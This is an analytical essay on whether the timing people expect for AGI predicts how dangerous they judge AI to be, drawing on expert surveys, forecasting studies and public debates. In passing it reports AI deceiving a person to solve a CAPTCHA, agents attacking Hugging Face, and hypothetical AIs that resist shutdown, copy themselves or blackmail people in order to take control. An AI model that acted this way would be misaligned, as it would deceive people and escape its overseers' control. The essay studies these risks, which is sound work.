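These totals don't show whether the researchers who expected AGI latest were the least worried. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, half might expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2070, with 450 of the 1,000 giving at least a 10% chance of disaster. The totals would be the same whether all 450 expected AGI in 2035, in which case dates would predict worry very well, or 225 came from each half, in which case dates wouldn't predict it at all.

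The percentages also depend on the question's wording. A respondent could count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an outcome "as bad as human extinction" if she thought it equally bad. Changing the question moved about one respondent in eight across the 10% threshold, the difference between 38% and 51%.

The dates are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of two versions. In the first, respondents gave the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the second, they gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first version and 34 years away with the second. Other respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.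 Their combined answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than the answer for tasks, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

Some of the variation in researchers' dates comes from which survey form they happened to receive, which has nothing to do with how dangerous they think AI is. Comparing each researcher's date with their estimate of the danger would therefore make the link between the two look weaker than it is. Background could also distort the comparison. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. If the two groups also differed in how much they trust technology, dates and worry could be correlated even if nobody had inferred one from the other.

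Respondents also expected a delay between machines that match people and machines that far surpass them. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at every profession would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Someone who thinks only vastly superhuman AI could threaten humanity might therefore not expect the danger until decades after 2047.

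### Is AGI "too far away to be worth worrying about"?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked more directly about how far off AGI is. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the 2022 survey. The rest included PhD students, LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

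Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them agreed with both.

A respondent could agree with both without contradicting herself. She might think AGI is too distant to worry about but that weaker systems could soon help someone make a biological weapon. In the notation used earlier, she would put most of the near-term risk in b(H). She might also think worrying is a job for specialists, or might just have agreed with anything that sounded responsible.

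The next table shows the average ratings on some of the statements, where 1 is strong disagreement and 5 is strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
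| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' answers fit the idea that people with shorter timelines worry more. They were the least likely to call AGI too distant, the most likely to think existing methods could produce it, and by far the most worried. But most people who choose a career in safety research have already decided that AGI is worth worrying about.

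Respondents in industry, the group closest to insiders, don't fit the pattern. They were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too distant, but slightly more inclined to say that people overstate the risks. These gaps, 0.25 and 0.30 points on a five-point scale, could easily be chance, because only about 16% of respondents (at most 18 people) worked in industry.

Another problem with the statement about distance is that it combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 but is already worried would disagree with it. So would someone who expects harmless AGI in 2030, since she doesn't think it is far away. According to Field, answers to this statement are highly correlated with other beliefs, but some of that correlation is inevitable, because anyone who agrees has already said she isn't worried about AGI.

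Respondents' strongest disagreements were about what AI will be like. Those who expected AIs to be tools without their own goals tended to think people could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to want researchers to be concerned. This division is much closer to LeCun's argument about the wish to dominate than to Ng's about Mars.

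Field also reports that people with shorter "timelines" were less worried, but in this survey a timeline is when a person *wants* AGI, from "never" to "as fast as possible", not when they expect it. People who wanted AGI soon mostly thought that they could turn off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it mostly disagreed (1.8). It isn't surprising that people who think AI is controllable want it sooner. The finding doesn't help to predict how worried someone is who merely expects AGI soon, so it doesn't contradict the idea that long timelines predict low concern.

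Familiarity with safety research could also help explain a correlation between short timelines and worry. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself. People who knew more about it were less likely to say that the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. If the reading both worries people and persuades them that AGI is near, short timelines and worry would be correlated even if the timelines weren't what worried them.

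### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why 22 people disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the institute's 2022 tournament, where each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected each to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

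Before the project began, the organisers asked the sceptics to read essays arguing for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions about the near future whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

Few participants changed their forecasts by much. The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

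The organisers defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% partly for this reason, after giving more weight to such a takeover. The gradual loss of control that Karpathy describes might not count either.

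Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. By this measure, later timelines can't explain any of the difference in the groups' risk estimates.

The organisers also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

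The sceptics expected such a long gap between powerful AI and AI in charge partly because they thought that many important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars have shown, and that AI would need much better robots to gain power over the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because it was too expensive or they had decided not to.

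### How much the dates explain

Suppose AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it has displaced people as the main force. The concerned group's 20% risk by 2100 is then the chance of displacement by 2100 multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if displacement happens. If the group were certain of displacement by then, this second risk would also be 20%. A sceptic who accepted that figure would get an overall risk of 0.12% only if she gave displacement by 2100 about a 0.6% chance. If the group were less certain of displacement, their second figure would be higher, and a sceptic who accepted it would have to give displacement an even lower chance.

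It is hard to get such a low figure from a median of 2450. If a sceptic spread the first half of her probability evenly between 2023 and 2450, she would give displacement about a 9% chance by 2100. With a conditional risk of 20%, her overall risk would be 1.8%, 15 times the sceptics' figure. To match that figure, she would have to lower the 9% to 0.6% by putting nearly all of the first half after 2100. Some sceptics did think the world changes very slowly, but it would be odd to give powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 while being almost certain that nothing like displacement could happen by then.

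If the sceptics' probability is spread evenly over the years before 2450, timing accounts for a factor of about 11 in the disagreement, and conditional risk accounts for the remaining factor of 15. Timing would then explain slightly less than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions and relies on a guess about how the sceptics' probability was distributed.

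Even that may overstate how much dates explain. Forecasting that humans will remain the main force until 2450 is close to forecasting that they won't lose control before then, so using the 2450 date to explain why the sceptics see little danger this century mostly restates their view. An AGI date would be a more independent explanation, but the two groups agreed on powerful AI, which is closer to AGI.

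### What else they disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four main questions. The question about timing is how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain. Sceptics thought this would require new breakthroughs and much better robots. The concerned participants thought existing methods might be enough, that human-level AI would then speed up its own improvement, and that an AI without a body could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

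The two groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction. The sceptics said AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. The concerned group replied that an AI with almost any goal could use the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and might see people as a threat.

Like the doubters in the 2022 tournament, the sceptics thought AI would struggle to reach people in remote places. One sceptic, whom the organisers call Claire, gave the example of Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea. Another mentioned the more than seven million people who live off the land in rural Papua New Guinea. The concerned group thought a superintelligent AI could first change the world so that people were less scattered, and could invent weapons no human has thought of.

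Finally, the sceptics had more faith in society's response. They expected developers to test important systems thoroughly and regulators to step in, as they have with self-driving cars. The concerned participants thought governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly and usually regulated a technology only after it had gone wrong.

Timelines also affected how two participants estimated the risk. A sceptic called James said that his view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected AGI to take longer to build than people think, then to need time to become misaligned, and then to take a long time to kill everyone, so the 2100 deadline lowered his estimate at several steps. A concerned participant called Xander would have added 10 percentage points to a baseline risk of 35% if evaluators concluded by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire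 resources and avoid being shut down, because that would mean AGI was closer.

For others it clearly wasn't the main part. In one call, Wesley, a concerned participant, tried to find out why Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley asked whether Blake thought highly capable AI would turn out fine or that it wouldn't arrive this century. Blake didn't rule out either possibility, but said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how these views led to such a low number.

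Blake's confidence had a different source, the belief that the world is so complicated that theories about disasters usually turn out to be wrong, as the Y2K warnings did. Wesley replied that complexity was no reason to expect people to be safe, because humans would survive in very few of the possible futures. Agreeing on a date for AGI would not have settled their dispute.

### A thousand years and a longer list of harms

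The organisers also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a fall of more than half in the world's population, and a large fall in human well-being. The sceptics' median implied a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the concerned group's median implied 40%.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
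| Any of the wider harms before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider harms, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the wider harms, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the wider harms in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The shorter periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.

The two groups' estimates in the last row are close mainly because the question about the next thousand years covered more kinds of harm, as well as a longer period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of harms over the same period, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years brought the two estimates to within a factor of 1.4. The sceptics do expect more of the harm to come later, but the last row doesn't show that the groups disagree only about timing.

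Most of the risk the sceptics saw from AI this century was of harms other than extinction. They gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for others, for example by creating a worldwide surveillance state, and another 2.5% chance that AI would cause similar misery without anyone intending it. "Misery" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 when the project took place. The sceptics were more worried about the first of these outcomes than the concerned group, which gave it only a 2% chance.

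Several sceptics also rejected the idea that a low probability meant low concern. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of the population within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. One sceptic, Gus, said that a 1% risk was high. Blake thought that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of such a disaster was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". Someone who knew only Blake's estimate of existential catastrophe would probably misjudge Blake's views on policy.

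### Safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median forecast was that AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people by 2033. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

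People who gave later dates tended to give lower risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation could be moderate or nonexistent.

Even if the correlation between timelines and risk estimates is right, it would help little in predicting a particular person's risk estimate. The average risk estimate was 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. For someone whose predicted AGI date was one standard deviation later than average, the best guess would be about 28%. But risk estimates among people with that date would still have a standard deviation of about 23 points, so 5% or 50% would be unsurprising.

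Sixteen of the 59 respondents (about 27%) gave a date after 2035, which is a long timeline by the ten-year standard. No respondent put the risk below 5%, so all 16 combined a long timeline with a substantial risk estimate. This shows that the combination exists, but not that it is common, because people who think AI is safe are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk.

The selection of participants also makes the correlation harder to interpret. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has less reason to join the field now than someone who expects it in 2029, so she may join only if she thinks the risk is extreme, not just moderate. This would link late dates to high estimates of risk among the people who attended. The survey found a weak tendency in the other direction, so the link between late dates and low estimates of risk could be stronger among people who work on AI more generally. The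 narrow range of dates, from 2027 to 2045, may also have made the link look weaker than it is.

People with dates up to 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. But the question was about how to change the current division of effort, so a person could be very worried about misaligned AI and still want to move money from it to a danger that gets less attention. 73% of respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

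### Shared assumptions

In the 2023 dispute, there was a much stronger correlation, 0.72 across all 22 participants, between the estimated risk of existential catastrophe and the estimated chance of rapid economic growth. Rapid growth meant world GDP exceeding its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's estimates of this chance ranged from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to about 11%.

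The date by which someone expects explosive growth is a fairly good sign of how soon they expect AI to transform the world, though it isn't a date for AGI. The correlation is probably much higher than it would be in a random sample, because the organisers chose people from opposite ends of the range of risk estimates and left out everyone in the middle.

Participants also estimated what the risk would be if the growth did happen. Ten of the 22 gave a higher risk, eight gave a lower one, and four gave the same one. If people had inferred the danger from the speed of progress, nearly all of them should have given a higher risk. In the concerned group, where people expected fast growth and were very worried, six of the 11 would have been less worried if it happened.

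One of these six, called Stella, thought there was a 52% chance of such growth, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it happened and about 20% if it didn't. This was partly because the organisers counted only economic output that people controlled, so growth of 15% would mean that people had managed to control very powerful AI. Vincent, another concerned participant, put the risk at 60% with the growth and 14% without it, because AI that could transform the economy would probably also be able to destroy the world.

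Fast growth and high risk could go together in these forecasts because both depend on more general assumptions, even though people disagreed about what one implied for the other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who believes this will expect AI to spread slowly and people to have time to deal with its dangers. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Someone who thinks of AI as a new, more intelligent species will expect rapid change and expect it to go badly for us.

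Trust in particular people may have had a similar effect. By their own estimates, of everything that could happen by 2030, the sceptics would have learned most about the risk from superforecasters becoming worried about AI. The concerned group would have learned a lot from leading alignment researchers halving their risk estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. If people also get their AGI timelines from those they trust, each group will share both timelines and risk estimates, and few members will have worked out one from the other.

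A sceptic of AI risk who became convinced that AGI would arrive in 2030 might become much more worried if she had been counting on slow change to give people time to respond. The new date would make much less difference if she doubted the risk mainly because she thought no AI could reach everyone in Iqaluit and rural Papua New Guinea.

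## Common ways the two questions are confused

People often treat evidence about when AGI will arrive as evidence about how dangerous it will be, or assume that anyone who worries about the danger must think AGI is near. Each inference needs an extra premise, which people rarely state. The premise is sometimes plausible, and the conclusion may then be right, but the premise needs its own argument.

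### Reading a survey about dates as a survey about danger

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, sent 193 fellows of the American Association for AI a single question, asking when we would achieve superintelligence. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is roughly an intellect far smarter than the best humans in almost every field. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

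| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article on the results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But Etzioni hadn't asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. He drew that conclusion from their predicted dates by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

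One of the 54 who answered "more than 25 years" was Stuart Russell, who was already well known for warning about AI. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning classed Russell as someone who saw no threat. The same reasoning also classed Bostrom that way. He thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and had written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close.

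Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey that Bostrom had cited, which did ask about danger. By their account, more than half of the respondents, drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers, saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance or extremely bad. That question combines mildly bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so the answers don't show how many respondents feared extinction. More than half also thought the chance of human-level AI would take more than 25 years to reach 50%. If both figures describe the same group, at least one respondent gave both a late date and a substantial chance of a bad outcome.

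Etzioni's position was more reasonable than the headline. The 20 fellows who answered "never" saw superintelligence as no threat, so his survey did provide some evidence of how they saw the danger. According to Inverse, he also accepted that malevolent AI was worth thinking about over 50 or 100 years, but objected to calling it urgent. The fellows' forecasts have also held up so far. None expected superintelligence within ten years, a period that ended in March 2026.

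In his response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni said that claims about AI risk should rest on data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Etzioni's survey supports low concern only if nobody has to start work on a risk more than 25 years ahead. Dafoe and Russell say that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore climate change. Etzioni could answer that people can already measure global warming, whereas clear signs of danger from superintelligence will appear later, while there is still time to act.

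Etzioni made roughly this argument in a later article for the same magazine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post that summarises it, lists the early warning signs he would watch for, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and AI that can formulate its own learning problems. He thought that passing the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, would come too late to be a useful warning. The post adds that anyone who deploys self-driving cars and AI doctors will already have solved limited versions of the safety problem, but leaves open whether those solutions would work for AGI.

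This is a sensible list of signs that AGI is coming, but some dangers could arrive before those signs do. For example, in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Yann LeCun was still saying that fully self-driving cars didn't exist.

### From the limits of LLMs to the safety of AI

In August 2024 the University of Bath announced a study of large language models (LLMs) in a press release headlined *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (University of Bath, 2024). The study, by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, was about "emergent abilities", skills that LLMs seem to gain as they get bigger without being trained for them. If bigger models could suddenly acquire the ability to reason and plan, nobody would know what the next one might do.

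After thousands of experiments, the researchers concluded that the apparent new abilities came from memory, skill with language and in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following a few examples in its prompt. The press release's conclusion was that LLMs were "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

Even if that were true of LLMs, AI could still pose a threat. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, warns at the end of the same press release that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

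Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi later supplied the missing premise in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025). He acknowledged that a completely different technology might pose an existential risk, but said there was no indication that this was likely or even possible. If he is right, policymakers can reasonably concentrate on fake news and fraud, as he recommends. But he can't learn from experiments on LLMs whether another technology will work. LeCun and Ilya Sutskever both doubt that LLMs as they are will be enough, and both founded companies to build what they think is missing.

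Doubts about LLMs are still a good reason to expect AGI later. Suppose someone gives LLMs a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2050 and thinks that if they fail, another approach has a 25% chance of getting there by then. Her total probability of AGI by 2050 is 55%. If she becomes certain that LLMs will fail, it drops to 25%. If she puts the risk at 10% given AGI, her estimate of the risk from AGI by 2050 falls from 5.5% to 2.5%. That is a large reduction, but she would also need to rule out the alternatives to bring it to zero.

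The study's reassurance about LLMs themselves also looks mistaken now. Tayyar Madabushi said in the press release that it was not valid to fear that a model would do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". That phrase describes fairly well what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. He could reply that AI companies have since trained models specifically to reason, so these skills didn't emerge on their own. That would defend the study's explanation of where abilities come from, but it wouldn't show that the newer models are safe.

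### What a failed forecast counts against

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. GPT-5 set benchmark records, but it had bugs, and many users thought it was worse than its predecessors for everyday use. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

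For an MIT Technology Review article that December, a journalist asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether they had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces the start of the article, reports that most of them now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." But the interviewees still thought AGI would be extremely dangerous. Russell said his case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner said a lot of people should be working on the problem if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

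The interviews show that these people's concern didn't depend on AGI arriving by a particular date, but they don't show that the concern is justified. Other evidence could still change their minds, though a sceptic might doubt that anything will if a disappointing model can't. If AI systems kept doing what people intended as they became more capable, including when they had good opportunities to do otherwise, that would be much more direct evidence against the danger than AGI arriving late.

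A missed date counts against the forecaster's model of progress, by an amount that depends on how confident the forecast was. When Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, he still gave a 73% chance that it wouldn't happen by then, so a miss would have counted little against him. Someone who confidently predicts AGI within two years, and repeats the prediction every two years, deserves much less patience.

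The risk estimate can change little when an early date passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by 2100, with a 20% risk if it arrives. Her estimate of the risk from AGI by 2100 is 18%. If 2028 ends without AGI and she keeps the rest of her forecast in proportion, her chance of arrival by 2100 falls to about 86% and her risk estimate to about 17%. She might reasonably lower the risk estimate further if she decides her whole model was wrong, especially if she also used it to estimate the danger.

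Slow progress also weakens arguments that depend on speed. An activist might call for an emergency pause on the grounds that AGI will arrive within two years, before any legislature can pass a law. If AGI then looks ten years away, she loses her reason for bypassing the legislature, though she may still have a good case for a law. Slow progress would also weaken the argument that AI will improve itself too fast for people to react. It would not affect Russell's argument that a machine with a badly specified goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

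Krishnan's complaint was about imminent AGI, so it was partly a fair comment on when AGI will arrive. To conclude that worriers were wrong about the danger, he or Sacks would have to assume that AGI is dangerous only if it comes soon. Someone might believe this because they trust people to solve the problem given enough time, but a poor product launch is not evidence for that assumption.

A single launch was also weak evidence about when AGI would arrive. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic that same August, reported that the people predicting catastrophe were becoming more panicked. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that by early 2026 many experts who had been sceptical of short timelines were suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Their change of mind makes "effectively proven wrong" look premature,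 though it doesn't prove that AGI is near.

### What a signature shows

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Around the same time, he publicly shared Geoffrey Hinton's concerns about AI, and people on Twitter wondered whether he had changed his mind about AGI. A colleague asked whether the letter would create "unjustified fears of imminent AGI". Marcus replied that his beliefs hadn't changed and that he still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI.

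The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gives no date for AGI. The other well-known appeal of that year, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that asks the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention AGI or give a date for it. Its signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Sutskever, Altman and Demis Hassabis.

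Marcus's colleague had some reason to read urgency into the pause letter. The letter says that AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and demands an immediate halt. The Future of Life Institute says in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it assumes AGI is possible "and sooner than many expected". But it tells readers who think AGI is hype that this is OK, since even AI scientists disagree about it. It adds that AI systems keep getting more powerful whatever people call them, and that malicious actors can misuse them.

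For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the earliest signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope that the pause would happen, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Many wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, and worried about misinformation, fraud or the use of AI in war.

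The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but signed it because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. He said doomsday was not upon us and that he wasn't claiming to know whether it was coming. Another signatory, James Koppel, worried most about existential risk. These accounts come from a course paper based on a small group of signatories who chose to reply, so they can't show what the tens of thousands of others believed. They do show that a signature is a poor guide to someone's timeline, and often to whether they fear extinction.

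The security expert Bruce Schneier said in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots. But he expected to see any new security risks "coming long before they get here".

Writers concerned about AI risk also sometimes merge the two questions. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists eminent researchers to show that experts take the subject seriously, but a researcher could qualify with strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". Inclusion on the list therefore doesn't show whether a researcher thought AGI was near, dangerous or both.

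Signing a call for action on AI risk doesn't imply a short timeline, because people have good reason to act early if safeguards take a long time to develop. In the survey of the 2026 summit on existential security, everyone with a long timeline saw a substantial risk. Worry may still be weak evidence of a short timeline, since the survey found a slight tendency for more worried respondents to have shorter timelines.

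### Danger without AGI

Marcus could sign the pause letter without expecting AGI soon because his main worry was about the AI that companies already had. He complained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that much of the literature treats the risk from AI as if it were the risk from AGI. In the near term, he was more worried about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but that companies deploy widely and connect to other software.

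Marcus argued that power, and especially access, often matters more than intelligence. A person of modest intelligence with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He noted that investors had just given the startup Adept $350 million to connect language models to nearly every kind of software, and that according to OpenAI an LLM had tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. He cited a Europol report on how criminals could use LLMs for fraud, impersonation and propaganda, and thought terrorists using them might even start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19.

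Access is a good explanation of how a system well short of AGI could do great harm, and the Hugging Face attack is a small example. But people decide what to connect AI to, so limiting its access is a possible remedy. Unreliability also increases some risks and reduces others. A model that invents facts is dangerous in a hospital, but it is also less useful to a terrorist trying to make a pathogen.

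Marcus didn't claim to know how likely the worst outcomes were. He had mentioned 1% in a tweet, but called it a thought experiment and said only that the chance wasn't zero. When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked where AI ranked among the world's other problems, Marcus replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but people should still work on it. That is a good reason to do some work on AI risk, though anyone with a fixed budget still has to decide how much.

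Two months later, Marcus did not sign the extinction statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). The Taipei Times (2023) reported him saying that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete" and that poorly controlled AI posed many risks, "maybe not literally existential". In 2026 he still said that AI posed many real risks but would not kill all humans.

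"AGI is far off" would imply "AI is safe for now" if AGI were the only kind of AI that could do serious harm. But less capable AI can clearly be used for fraud, and it could probably cause disasters that kill many people. It is much more plausible that only AGI could cause extinction, because killing everyone is far harder than killing many. Someone who shares Marcus's doubts about AGI can therefore think extinction very unlikely in the next 20 years and still want governments to restrict what companies connect their AI systems to. In the formula for risk by a given year, her estimate would come almost entirely from b(H), the term for systems short of AGI, and a later date for AGI would not lower that term.

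## Does a later arrival make the outcome safer?

A later arrival might lower the risk from AGI itself, though not the risk from weaker systems. In the formula used earlier, r would then be smaller for arrival in 2060 than in 2030, presumably because people had used the extra years to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides some evidence that experts expect this, although the panel answered a slightly different question.

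### What the expert panel forecasts

The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Most aren't insiders. When the panel began in 2025, 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In the first three surveys, though, the industry experts' forecasts didn't differ systematically from those of the other groups.

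In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the expert panel's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. In it, the experts gave forecasts of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one set of forecasts for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to people, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work.

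| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Rapid compared with slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | about 12 times |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 times |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 times |

A slow start greatly lowers the risk in these forecasts, but they still put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity this century at 2%. With a population of eight billion, more than a tenth would be over 800 million people.

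The experts don't seem to think slow progress merely postpones the same danger. Suppose it delayed everything in the rapid scenario by 20 years, so that AI matched the best humans in about 2050, the panel's median year for AGI. The risk by 2050 would then be 1%, the same as the experts' forecast. But the risk by 2100 would equal the rapid scenario's risk by 2080, which is about 8% if the risk after 2050 is spread evenly, whereas the experts forecast 2%.

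Part of the gap could come from worlds where a slow start means AGI doesn't arrive this century. But to explain the whole gap, a slow start would have to cut the chance of arrival by 2100 to about a quarter. That looks too low, because the panel gives an 80% chance overall and puts most of that chance after 2039. So the median expert probably thinks AGI would be less dangerous if it came later. This inference is rough because each figure is a separate median and may come from a different person.

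The experts gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage, will happen by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts give even odds that it comes by 2035, so the overall chance by then is about 31%. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AGI.

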